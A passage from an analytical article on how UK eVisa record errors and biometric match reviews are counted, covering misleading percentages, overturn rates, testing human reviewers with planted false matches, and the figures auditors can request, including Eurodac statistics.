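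The official monthly series is lower, at 64,778 errors from September 2025 to May 2026, or about 7,200 a month. *eVisa Problems* (2026), by the3million, explains that the series covers only errors that people reported through the web form and that staff corrected.

Figures for February 2026 suggest how much difference this makes. The Home Office received about 4,100 web forms a week and found no error in 40% of them, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter. That leaves roughly 9,800 genuine reports in four weeks, but the official series shows 7,604 corrections for the month. Some of the other 2,200 may be duplicates or errors that staff fixed in March, and some may still be uncorrected. Readers could tell these apart if the department also published how many reports it received, accepted and still had open.

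Campaigners think the total is far higher. Narita cites the3million's estimate that there could have been up to 940,000 errors between December 2020 and September 2025. The group compared the number of reports it had received about two large incidents with the number of affected records the Home Office had disclosed. It now assumes that for every affected person who contacts it, 500 others don't.

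Two incidents are weak evidence for that ratio. Many people caught up in a mass failure may never notice it, whereas someone who loses a job offer over a wrong eVisa will. The estimate works out at about 16,000 errors a month, which is hard to believe for the early years, when far fewer people had eVisas, but more plausible for 2025.

Complaints to the regulator can't settle the question either. In December 2025 the ICO said it couldn't count its eVisa complaints because it didn't record them in an easily searchable form. It had 851 cases about the Home Office from the previous two years. Checking just one year's cases, about 425 at three to four minutes each, would have taken 21 to 28 hours and exceeded the cost limit for information requests. The search would have been unnecessary if the complaint record had included a field for eVisas.

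### 0.02% of records, or 46,000 records

According to Pursglove's 2024 figures, about 46,000 records, or 0.02% of the total, had merged identities, which sounds negligible as a percentage but alarming as a count. Together, the figures imply a database of about 230 million records, more than three times the population of the UK. Many of those records must belong to people who live abroad or have several records each, and most of them will never need an eVisa.

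| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Is the database becoming more accurate? | The percentage of records with an error, measured the same way each year |
| How many staff do the repairs need? | The number of records still to repair |
| How likely is an eVisa holder to be affected? | Affected holders as a share of all holders |
| How much harm did the errors do? | The number of people affected, for how long, and what they lost |

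The third figure could be much higher than 0.02%. If each of the 46,000 records had belonged to a different person among ten million eVisa holders, about 0.5% of holders, or one in 217, would have had a faulty record. If each record had combined two holders' details, the share would have been nearly 1%.

The minister wrote in the 2026 letter that under 0.004% of 220 million records could be mixed, which is fewer than 8,800. That is a large improvement if the Home Office counted the same thing both times. But Pursglove had referred to records with "an identity issue", which may be a broader category.

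The letter also stated that more than 99.9% of 24 million eVisa checks in February had led to no reported issue. This is a percentage of checks rather than people, and one person can account for many checks. Someone whose account is locked may be unable to start a check, so the people with the worst problems may be missing from the total.

### What a low overturn rate can mean

The overturn rate is the share of matches that reviewers reverse. In the two invented offices below, the reviewers never reject a correct match.

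| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| False matches among them | 3 | 30 |
| False matches the reviewers rejected | 3 | 3 |
| Overturn rate | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| False matches that got through | 0 | 27 |

Two offices could publish the same overturn rate even if Office A has accurate matches and attentive reviewers, while the reviewers in Office B miss nine errors out of ten.

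An overturn rate also depends on which cases are reviewed. Home Office figures on age disputes, which don't involve biometrics, illustrate this. According to EIN, border officials decided between July and December 2025 that 1,885 people who claimed to be children were adults. Of these, 949 went on to a full age assessment. So far, 326 people have been found to be children, and 377 cases are pending.

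The 326 children are 17% of everyone the officials judged to be adults and 34% of the 949 who went on to a full assessment. If the pending cases are among those 949, the children are 57% of the 572 people with a result. None of these percentages is the officials' true error rate, because nobody fully assessed the other 936 people, and those who were assessed may have looked younger or had better legal help. The Home Office published all the numbers, which at least lets readers see the problem.

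An office could have experts re-examine a random sample of biometric matches, including ones that nobody disputed. This works well if errors are common. If only one match in 3,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no false matches, and the office will learn only that the error rate is unlikely to exceed 0.3%. Checking that sample would take 250 hours of expert time at 15 minutes a match.

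### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An office can measure what its reviewers miss by adding wrong matches to their normal work. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags.

To test the reviewers, an organiser from outside the review team collects pairs of samples from different people that the software scored above its threshold. The organiser gives each pair an ordinary-looking case file and puts it in the queue. Reviewers know that the office runs such tests but not which cases are tests. When the reviewer decides, a hidden flag stops the case before the system can send a letter, request a transfer or link two records. The organiser then tells the reviewer the right answer, deletes the case and searches the database to check that nothing remains.

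If the flag failed, a planted match could create a merged identity. The samples should come from volunteers or carry invented identities, so that no migrant's file is at risk. Telling reviewers the correct answers also gives them the feedback that White and colleagues thought passport officers lacked.

The pairs used to test reviewers have to be as hard to tell apart as real false matches. A test built from past errors will make reviewers look better than they are, because an office only has the errors that somebody caught, and those were probably easier to spot than the rest.

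Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. They would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or more if their true rate were 36%, and the same chance of catching 12 or fewer if it were 81%. A test with only 20 planted errors can't distinguish a team that misses most errors from one that catches four in five.

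For larger tests, a simple formula gives the number of planted errors, n, needed for a margin of error E on either side:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

If the expected detection rate, p, is 60%, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires about 93 planted errors, and a margin of five points requires about 369.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
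| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

About 100 different pairs are enough to show whether a team has a serious problem, and 400 give an error rate precise enough to track from year to year. Showing the same 20 pairs to 20 reviewers also produces 400 answers, but if three of the pairs happen to be very hard, nearly everyone will get them wrong, which inflates the team's error rate.

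An office that reviews 10,000 matches a week could plant 100 errors a week and have 400 within a month. Reviewing those 400 would take about 20 hours. At the same rate of one in a hundred, a small country with 100 matches a week would need almost two years to plant 100 errors. It could plant them more often, but people notice mismatches more readily when they are common. Even one planted error in a hundred is about 30 times the rate of detected false matches in Eurodac, so the test will probably overstate how well reviewers do without planted errors. If testing is continuous, the extra alertness is a benefit because it also helps reviewers catch real errors.

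The office also has to record how many correct matches the reviewers reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted errors.

The office can use the detection rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers found 30 false matches in a year and catch 60% of them, there were about 50 in total, and about 20 went unnoticed. A test with 20 planted errors leaves a wide range for that total, from about 37 to 83. A test with 400 narrows the range to between 46 and 55. These estimates assume that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

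### What an auditor should ask for

| Figure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False matches found after review | Errors that reviewers let through | It falls if people stop looking |
| Overturn rate by reviewer | Someone who approves everything | Chance decides who gets the few false matches |
| Overturn rate by nationality | Less accurate software, or more suspicious reviewers | It doesn't show which |
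| Time per case | Reviews too short for a real comparison | A file left open over lunch looks like careful work |
| Time to correction | Errors that last for months | An average can hide the longest waits |
| Repeat errors | Repairs that failed | Staff may log each report as a new problem |

A reviewer in the 10,000-match office would handle about 700 matches a week. At one false match in 3,000, they would see about one a month, so for a long time any differences between colleagues' results would be mostly luck. Planted errors are a fairer way to judge individual reviewers.

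Planted errors can also help explain a difference between nationalities. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors for one group and 60% for another, the difference can't come from how often the software makes real errors. About 82 planted errors per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the planted pairs have to be equally difficult for both groups, which is hard to arrange.

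An auditor measuring time to correction should ask when the count starts and how long the slowest cases take. The Home Office aims to fix most eVisa errors within five working days and complex ones within 15, and according to the minister's letter it met these targets in over 97% of cases. At 4,100 reports a week, the remaining 3% could be about 120 people every week. The automatic reply to the web form once promised a correction within ten working days, but the3million (2025) found that the Home Office had replaced this promise with a warning about very high volumes.

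Administrative reviews are internal checks on immigration decisions. Inspectors found that they took an average of 836 days for cases under the post-Brexit residence scheme, compared with a service standard of 28 days, according to EIN.

eu-LISA's yearly reports on Eurodac cover the first row of the table, because they include the false matches that countries have notified. Eurodac's statistics have included other errors for much longer. The European Commission's *Annual report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2011) broke down the failures of 2010 by country. Late data from Greece accounted for 353 of the 362 missed hits, and Eurodac rejected 19% of Malta's transmissions, compared with an average of 9%. Auditors can use such a breakdown to decide which office to visit first. The Commission blamed the rejections mainly on poor scans, human error and wrongly configured equipment.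 By 2025 the average share of rejected fingerprint sets had fallen to about 3%.

Even a detailed statistical series can mislead if practice changes. In 2010 some countries fingerprinted people again after a transfer, and Eurodac counted each repeat fingerprinting as a new asylum application, which inflated the number of repeat applicants. The false match count could mislead in a similar way now that experts no longer have to check every match. If countries report fewer false matches for 2026, the software may have improved, or experts may have examined fewer matches. Readers would need to know how many matches the experts examined to tell which.
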